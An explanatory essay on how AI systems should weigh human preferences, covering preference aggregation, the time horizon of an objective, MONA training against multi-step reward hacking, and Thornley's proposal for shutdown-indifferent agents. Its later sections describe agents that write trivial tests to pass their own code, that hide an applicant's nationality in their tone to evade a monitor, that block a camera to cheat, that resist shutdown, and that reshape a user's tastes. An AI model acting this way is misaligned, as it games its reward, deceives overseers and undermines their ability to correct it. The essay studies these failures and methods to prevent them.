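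Two people can support the same planned road because they expect opposite effects from it. A shopkeeper expects it to bring traffic past her door, while her neighbor expects it to take traffic away from his garden. Once they share a forecast, one of them will change sides. A council that recorded only their votes would report unanimous support, even though the road is bound to disappoint one of them.

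The shopkeeper and her neighbour have put contradictory probabilities into the second term of the formula for overall worth. This also matters for Harsanyi's sum because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, his theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Mongin proved in 1995 that when beliefs differ, a group ranking that follows the standard theory and respects every unanimous preference is essentially impossible unless it copies one person's ranking. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler responded by weakening the principle so that unanimity binds the group only when people agree about the relevant probabilities.

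If a system refused to help whenever people's forecasts conflict, it would rule out friendly bets. Suppose two friends each stake £10 on a football match, and each is 70 per cent confident of winning. Each expects to gain £4, and they can't both be right. But having a stake also makes the match more fun, which is worth £1 to each of them. On a shared forecast of 50 per cent, neither expects to gain any money, but both still gain that £1. Their agreement is spurious where it rests on the money, but unlike the duellists, they also have a genuine shared reason to go ahead, because both enjoy the match more.

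Even a wholly spurious agreement can be a reason not to interfere, because adults may take risks with their own money, but it is a much weaker reason to help. A system that knows both forecasts can at least tell each side what the other believes. The road's two supporters would probably want to know this before the council starts work.

### A product that its users would rather nobody had

Even when their beliefs are accurate, people can all choose something they would be better off without. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with social media. The experiment asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram, with a maps app for comparison.

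The researchers measured how much each student valued four weeks of access by asking how much money she would want for deactivating her account. They told her that they would later pick an amount at random. She would get a real offer only if her earlier answers suggested that she would accept it. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, since a student who exaggerated her price might miss an offer she would have liked.

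The students answered under three conditions. In the first, other students kept using the platform. In the second, the researchers would also ask all the other participants at the same university to deactivate, and some presumably would. In the third, every participant at the university would deactivate, including the student herself, and she could either pay for this to happen or ask for money to accept it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, gives the average answers:

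| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves and others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She leaves and others are free to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves (current users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves (with non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

On average, TikTok's users would pay to get rid of it if everyone else lost it too. Yet by the measure in the first row, the app is worth $55 a month to them, and an economist who relied on revealed preference would accept that figure.

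The gap between the rows suggests how much other people's use costs someone who is not on the platform. Compared with her present situation, a TikTok user is $55 worse off if she leaves alone and $24 better off if everyone else leaves too. She is off TikTok in both cases, so the $79 difference comes from whether other students are still on it. For Instagram the difference is $53. These estimates are rough, partly because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which could inflate the first row. That tendency would not by itself explain why users were willing to pay for the platform to disappear.

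Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. When they asked users who wanted the platform gone why they kept using it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. The maps app has no social side, and only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without it.

The results for individual students are less one-sided than the averages. In the scenario where everyone leaves, 60 per cent of TikTok users but only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform. When asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without their platform. Apparently, many TikTok users would pay for a month without TikTok on campus but would not want it gone for ever. All the students were adults at college, and the researchers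 expect the amounts to differ for other groups.

A student who opens TikTok every day prefers being on it to being left out, but she would prefer a campus without it to either. She is not mistaken about what will follow, and she need not be weak-willed. Both are overall preferences, but only the first can show in her behaviour, because she can't close anyone else's account. Inviting everyone to leave together would not be enough. In the second condition, students who knew that others might leave still wanted to be paid $39 or $37 to leave. An assistant that served each student separately would therefore keep all of them on the platform. It would do better to help them make a joint commitment, under which nobody has to leave until enough others have agreed.

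Non-users' preferences again raise the difficulty with Dworkin's definition. Among non-users, 83 per cent would pay something to have TikTok off campus for four weeks, and 56 per cent would do so for Instagram. They want *other people* to stop doing something, so their preference is external under Dworkin's wording. But many of them presumably want this because they are being left out. A planner who ignored their preferences on Dworkin's principle would discard the best evidence of the harm. The planner should count what the platform does to non-users' lives and set aside disapproval of how other students spend an evening, but the amount a non-user would pay doesn't show how much of it reflects each.

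The brief concludes that the case for restricting design features that make people afraid of being left out is particularly clear. This seems fairer than a ban, since 40 per cent of the TikTok users did not put a negative value on the app's existence.

### Standards in place of preferences

These difficulties have led some philosophers to doubt that preferences should be a system's target at all. Gabriel raises three moral objections to revealed preference. First, people sometimes prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction, a strong bias towards the present or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, people have preferences about how others behave, for instance about their sexuality, and a system that automatically counted these preferences could restrict others' freedom. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances, so a system that learned from the choices of someone used to deprivation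 would underestimate her needs. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone who has had little opportunity and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone with a more fortunate life.

He adds two practical problems. Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, so an observer has to make controversial assumptions about how rational people are. And choices are reliable evidence only about situations people meet, which leaves out most emergencies.

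Following the preferences that a person would have if she were informed and reasoned well would help someone who didn't know that a product was dangerous, but not someone who knows and wants to be hurt. It would also do nothing about malice, because people can be well informed and still be bigoted.

Gabriel next considers people's interests, such as health, security, education and relationships. A system that looked after these would not assist in self-harm, and it would take account of the deprivation that the poor woman has learned to accept. But having an interest in something does not give anyone a right to it. Stealing may be in a person's interest, and it might be in a whole society's interest to blame an innocent person to prevent a riot. The kidney donor is another counterexample, since a system that protected her interests would obstruct her donation. Gabriel concludes that a system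 should follow moral principles that can combine a person's directions with limits on what anyone may do to others. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, without first settling which moral theory is true.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, more specifically, that a system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It puts her lasting values ahead of a passing request and refuses to help her harm others.

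Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that companies already do something like this when they pay people to compare a chatbot's replies. The companies usually ask which reply is more helpful, honest or harmless, so the raters judge whether a reply meets a standard and reveal little about what they want for themselves. Judging by a standard also affects who should do the rating. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will approve it, so a developer might give more weight to the people it targets. For copyrighted stories, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders might have a veto, however many readers would enjoy the stories.

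Supporters of many negotiated standards have practical reasons for preferring them to a single total of everyone's preferences. Nobody could calculate that total for humanity, and no company or government with a realistic chance of building a system to serve it has an incentive to make the system impartial. People who will never agree on how to rank every outcome may still agree that an assistant shouldn't help one user defraud another.

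Roles can be ambiguous too. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and on speaking up for her, while physicians may focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A system that serves both has to fit two roles. Li also warns that negotiation places a burden on communities, and that those with weak institutions may get worse results. When actual agreement is missing, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow designers to use norms that people *would* agree to, but somebody then has to guess what those norms are, and the guess may favour whoever makes it.

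The proposal gives a reasonable answer about the kidney donor. An assistant's role is to help her carry out a lawful and considered decision, so it books the tests. A surgeon's role includes refusing operations that are too dangerous for the patient, so a system that screens donors should sometimes turn her down, even though her own assistant was right to help her. But a role rarely settles everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, which includes working out whether she is ranking activities or futures. For some systems the role suggests an answer. A revision app should probably follow the student's overall preference, and a games console can follow her intrinsic one. A general assistant has to do both jobs, often on the same evening, so its role doesn't determine which preference to follow.

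Gabriel also asks whether only human interests count, and some researchers now ask a similar question about AI systems. *AI Revealed Preferences*, published in August 2026, measured how twenty models from ten companies choose between tasks that they then have to begin. The models picked the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they nearly always favoured questions designed to elicit the kind of writing they produce when free to write anything. The study defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another and takes no position on whether the models have experiences or moral status, so its results can't settle whether anyone should count these preferences. In Fanciullo's terms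 they are behavioural, so satisfying them need not benefit the models. Someone who thinks they matter morally needs a further argument, either that the models feel attracted to or repelled by the tasks, or that a disposition to choose is enough without any feeling. A company may still have to take the dispositions into account because many of its customers want help with the tedious work that the models tend to cut short.

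## How far ahead the objective should look

A system that works for one user and follows her overall preference still needs a *time horizon*, the point at which its objective stops counting outcomes. The designer has to choose this point because nobody can score the results of an evening forever, and the choice can reverse the system's advice.

So far, each activity's later effect on the student has been a single number, −5 for scrolling and +4 for studying. Suppose each effect comes in two parts. Scrolling has an effect of −2 the next day, because she struggles through the exam, and −3 after that, because of her mark. Studying has an effect of +1 the next day and +3 after that.

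| What the objective counts | Scrolling | Study | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening | 6 | 2 | Scrolling |
| The evening and the next day | 4 | 3 | Scrolling |
| Everything | 1 | 6 | Study |

A system that counts one more day comes closer to the right answer but still recommends scrolling. In other cases, looking slightly further ahead makes the error worse. Suppose a vaccination is worth −1 on the first day because the needle hurts, −2 the next day because of a fever, and 8 in later protection. Its total value is 5, but it comes out as −1 if the objective counts only the first day and −3 if it counts the first two.

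A designer can also give later outcomes less weight instead of ignoring everything past a cutoff. If each of the student's three stages gets a fixed fraction of the previous stage's weight, the system recommends study only when that fraction is above about 0.6.

### Adding a forecast at the cut-off

A short horizon does no harm if the designer adds a correct estimate of everything that comes after it. If she stops after the evening and adds −5 for scrolling and 4 for study, the totals are 1 for scrolling and 6 for study. If she stops after the next day and adds −3 and 3, the totals are the same. The estimate serves as a value function. Every outcome then counts toward the total, and the horizon determines only which outcomes the system scores from results and which somebody has to forecast.

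The forecaster may undervalue the distant future, counting only a fraction *k* of what the effects after the cut-off are worth. With a cut-off after the evening, study wins only if *k* is above 4/9, the same threshold as for present bias. With a cut-off after the next day, scrolling scores 4 − 3*k* and study 3 + 3*k*, so study wins if *k* is above 1/6. A forecaster with a *k* of 0.4 would therefore wrongly favour scrolling with the earlier cut-off and correctly favour study with the later one. This is a good reason to wait for results, provided the system can't tamper with them.

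### Long-term goals and narrower aims

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two kinds of system that learn what a person wants. An ambitious system learns her preferences about very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. Its aims for the coming months might be quite different from the ones she would choose. A narrow system learns the aims she is already pursuing, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct some of her errors, but only ones she could recognise.

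An ambitious assistant might conclude that the student should leave her course because another career would suit her deepest values better. A narrow assistant would learn that she is trying to finish a chapter by ten o'clock without keeping her flatmate awake. She wants to finish the chapter because of the exam, so this narrow aim is not an intrinsic preference. By helping her with it, the assistant relies on her forecast that the chapter will help with the exam instead of making its own. If the lecturer cancels the exam, the assistant can still tell her, because she would see at once that her plan rested on a mistake.

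Christiano thinks the ambitious system would be very hard to build. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about what they want, and one of his examples is the difference between activities they really want to pursue and ones they enjoy in the moment. He doubts that there is always a single fact about "what I want" for a system to discover. The system would also have to extend people's preferences to questions they have hardly considered, such as which kinds of creature matter. He does not see how to do this even with unlimited computing power.

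The narrow system is easier to build, but it seems to waste a machine's abilities. A clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use them. Christiano replies that people's present aims already include staying in control of their systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. A system could pursue these aims with all its ingenuity and leave long-term decisions to its users. It could also catch mistakes in a person's thinking without knowing the right conclusion, and with that help, people might make sophisticated plans themselves.

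### Does "short-term" mean candy?

Christiano has also written about systems that serve a person's *short-term preferences on reflection*, meaning what she would want to happen in the near future if she had thought about it long and well. In an online discussion, one participant asked whether such a system would give people candy, since on reflection they like the taste and avoid it only because of longer-term concerns, which the system would apparently ignore. Christiano answered that he ranks near-term events largely by their consequences, including long-term ones. He hadn't realised that anyone might think he meant ranking those events for their own sake.

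The questioner took "short-term preference" to mean an intrinsic preference, but Christiano meant an overall one. In his sense, the student's short-term preference is her preference about what to do tonight, and she ranks studying first because of the exam and the mark.

An earlier comment in the discussion had listed six ways in which a preference can be short or long. Four of them matter for the student:

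| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the events take place | This evening | Her career | Short |
| What the system optimises | A person's estimate of how good the next action is | A lasting goal, by whatever route works | Short |
| How much she has thought | What she says now | What she would say after long thought | Long |
| How she checks a plan | She understands the reasons for it | She follows a procedure that scores it, perhaps with help from other AI systems | Neither |

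Another participant compared this with chess. A player's long-term preference is to win the game, while her short-term preference on reflection ranks the possible next moves. According to one reply, a reasonable player would rank them by the true probability of winning after each. The ranking therefore accounts for the rest of the game, although she is choosing only one move.

One critic complained that Christiano used the term too loosely. Christiano seemed to mean narrow preferences, like making an appointment, when he argued that such systems would be safe, but preferences as broad as acquiring "flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" when he argued that they could compete with less careful systems. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were only a step in training, and that the finished system would learn from an even smarter one that could identify which resources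 were worth having. This makes his position consistent, but it requires people to trust the smarter system's choice of resources, which they may be unable to check.

Reflection also creates a problem when a user wants to turn the system off. The system may predict that, after long thought, she would want it to keep running. If it serves her reflected preference, it will resist being turned off. Christiano said that designers might want systems to accept correction in every case, even against the reflected preference. That seems right, because one of the most likely reasons for her to turn the system off is that it has wrongly predicted what she would want.

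### Scoring one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent some kinds of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps to get the reward.

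In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

With MONA, training favours the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. This is the two-term formula again, with the overseer's forecast in the second term. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing where it leads, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score.

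In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 1, and the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the scores from both steps, so trivial tests lead to a total of 2 and thorough tests to 1.6, and the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA leaves the code's score out of the reward for the tests, so that reward is 1 either way and the model gains nothing by making the tests trivial.

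Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern when they compared ordinary training with MONA. Ordinary training earned more reward but produced worse code, as judged by good tests the researchers had withheld, even though both methods used the same scores at each step. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

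The second experiment concerned loans. The model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. This model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The same change did not affect the model trained with MONA, whose decisions were about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

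In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. With ordinary training, the model still hid the nationality in its tone, probably because it was already reluctant to mention it. So the monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything.

In the third experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box. The agent can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it get both boxes into the hole and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original researchers' data for a version that trained a neural network to play. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and played as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it never cheated and played as intended in 99.9 per cent.

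### A horizon between one step and the whole game

The agent can also count rewards over the next few steps and add the overseer's estimate at the end, as in the student's example. Farquhar and colleagues varied this horizon in the camera game. When the overseer's estimates were accurate, one step was enough for the agent to play as intended. When they added noise to the estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to play well, much as the student needed a later cut-off when her forecaster was poor. But if the horizon was too long, the agent learned to block the camera.

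Even with very noisy estimates, the agent played well without cheating at some horizons. But the researchers could find those horizons because they knew what cheating looked like in their game. A designer who cannot recognise cheating in a real task cannot find a safe horizon by trying several and watching the results.

### Where the overseer's forecast comes from

The overseer can form her estimate in different ways. She might ask whether the action would help her if she had to finish the task herself, or help an agent that continued from there. She could also consult a research team or a prediction market, or simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline as the estimate depends more on outcomes the agent achieves. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases the reward on it, the method becomes ordinary training.

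They demonstrated the danger with the loan applications. They passed the rewritten text to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded the first agent according to the resulting decision, instead of asking for a judgement of the text. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the copy responded to that signal. Training one step at a time did not prevent this, because the approval depended on how the hidden message affected the decision.

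Outcomes are useful for judging advice when the adviser can affect them only by giving better advice. This explains the apparent conflict with the shopping experiments, in which people could judge a chatbot properly only after learning how their purchases had turned out. The chatbot's praise couldn't change a television's resolution, so the outcome was good evidence about its advice. The loan agent, by contrast, could influence the decision that determined its score.

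MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only a single step. A programming agent can still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a chatbot can still flatter the user who rates its reply. The agent also has an incentive to impress the overseer, for instance by making a useless action seem promising. Removing a reward for cheating does not guarantee that an agent will never cheat, since it may have learned to cheat elsewhere. In a later version of the camera game, though, training with MONA got an agent that already cheated to stop.

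The overseer's mistakes matter more under MONA because results cannot correct them directly. If she believes the rumour that the exam is off, she will approve of scrolling, and the failed exam will not lower the score she gave. She may also give a good plan a low score because it is too clever for her, and its later success will not raise that score. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because the overseer would give it a low score.

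In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a surprising plan that wins is a good plan. Where success is harder to measure, a surprising plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

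Real overseers will also lack the perfect estimates used in the camera game. Heath replaced them with simple statistical models trained to predict whether an action belonged to honest play or cheating. In his best run with these models, the agent never cheated but played as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. He points out that an agent failing at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. The result shows that a poor overseer can leave an agent useless, but it doesn't establish that a better-trained agent would remain honest.

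### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers how long the agent itself keeps running. An agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal if nobody shuts it down, so it may have a reason to resist shutdown. He proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, where a trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown. Such an agent may prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, which for Thornley means it would choose between them at random.

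Suppose an agent can do its work or put some of its effort into preventing a shutdown. The table gives the value of what it achieves in each case.

| | Shut down tonight | Runs until tomorrow | Chance of running until tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Resists shutdown | 4 | 9 | 90% |

An ordinary agent that maximises expected value will resist, because resisting is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 and working is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Working is better by 1 if the shutdown comes tonight and by 1 if it doesn't, so the agent works. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of runs of different lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down. (In this example the argument depends on resistance having a cost, since otherwise both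 columns would be ties.)

Making long and short runs equally valuable to the agent would not be enough, because any small improvement to the long run would then give the agent a reason to prefer it and perhaps to resist a short one. Thornley wants a lack of preference that survives such improvements, as people can have when choosing ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

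Thornley suggests training this pattern by giving an agent less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. He and his co-authors found that this worked well with simple reinforcement learning agents, though those are far less capable than agents that could prevent a shutdown.

MONA and Thornley's proposal restrict an agent's foresight in different ways. An agent trained with MONA can learn long plans only if the overseer can see the merit of each step. Thornley's agent can plan as far ahead as it likes within a run of a given length, which keeps it useful, but the proposal doesn't make its goals good. Thornley concedes that it might want only to make paperclips. A study app designed this way wouldn't give up anything to stop the student from deleting it, but it might recommend scrolling every evening until she deleted it. The proposal protects her chance to replace a bad objective,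 including one with the wrong horizon.

### When the objective outlasts the preference

A longer horizon also gives an agent more time to benefit from changing what its user wants. Suppose the student's assistant earns a reward each evening equal to her satisfaction. If it helps her study, her satisfaction is 5 every evening. If it pushes easy videos for five evenings, her satisfaction is only 3 on each of them, but she acquires a taste for the videos, and her satisfaction is 8 every evening after that.

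| Evenings counted | Help her study | Change her taste |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 40 | 39 |
| 9 | 45 | 47 |
| 30 | 150 | 215 |

An objective favours helping her if it counts up to eight evenings, and changing her if it counts nine or more. This happens because it scores each evening by the preferences she has that evening. A designer could instead score every evening by her current preferences. Then, if she now thinks little of easy videos, changing her taste would never score higher than helping her. But this rule would also give a good tutor no credit for teaching her to love chemistry, which she now finds only mildly interesting.

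A one-step objective removes the reward for gradually changing her taste, unless the overseer approves of the first few videos because they will change it. Heath therefore thinks that restricting the horizon suits recommendation systems, which can shift users' preferences through a long series of small steps. He expects the hard part to be designing an approval score that captures what users value rather than what keeps them watching. A short horizon doesn't stop a system from changing people by accident, however. If the videos that get the most clicks tonight happen to create a taste for more of them, a system that counts only tonight's clicks will still create that taste.

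*Constructive Alignment* argues that systems people use regularly will always influence what they come to want. Even making a choice can change a preference, since psychologists have found that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. The paper distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and abstract values, all of which can change. It proposes that designers should govern how preferences develop instead of treating current preferences as a fixed target, and should keep the changes coherent, based on accurate beliefs, free from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection.

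The campaign of easy videos fails this standard if the assistant conceals what it is doing, and a good chemistry tutor passes. Reflection is harder to use as a test when the change has also changed the person reflecting. Before the five evenings, the student would reject the plan to change her taste. A month later, she might think it over carefully and be glad of it. A designer who relies on her endorsement has to decide which answer counts, and an agent with a long enough horizon has an incentive to produce her later approval.

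People's considered judgements also vary when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each patient was described by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinking habits. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice among the 60 choices in each session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

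The researchers also trained a model on each person's choices. For the people whose answers and apparent reasoning both varied most, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. In three of four tests, the error rate also rose as more time passed after training. But this is weak evidence that people's values drift. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed only slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Much of the variation may come from hard choices and lapses of attention, and two weeks of hypothetical choices can't show how much people change over years.

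Some participants relied on fewer of the eight facts as the study went on. If they were getting tired, a system should follow their earlier choices, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Their choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. For example, a participant who stopped considering a patient's drinking could say whether she had decided it shouldn't matter or had just stopped reading that line.
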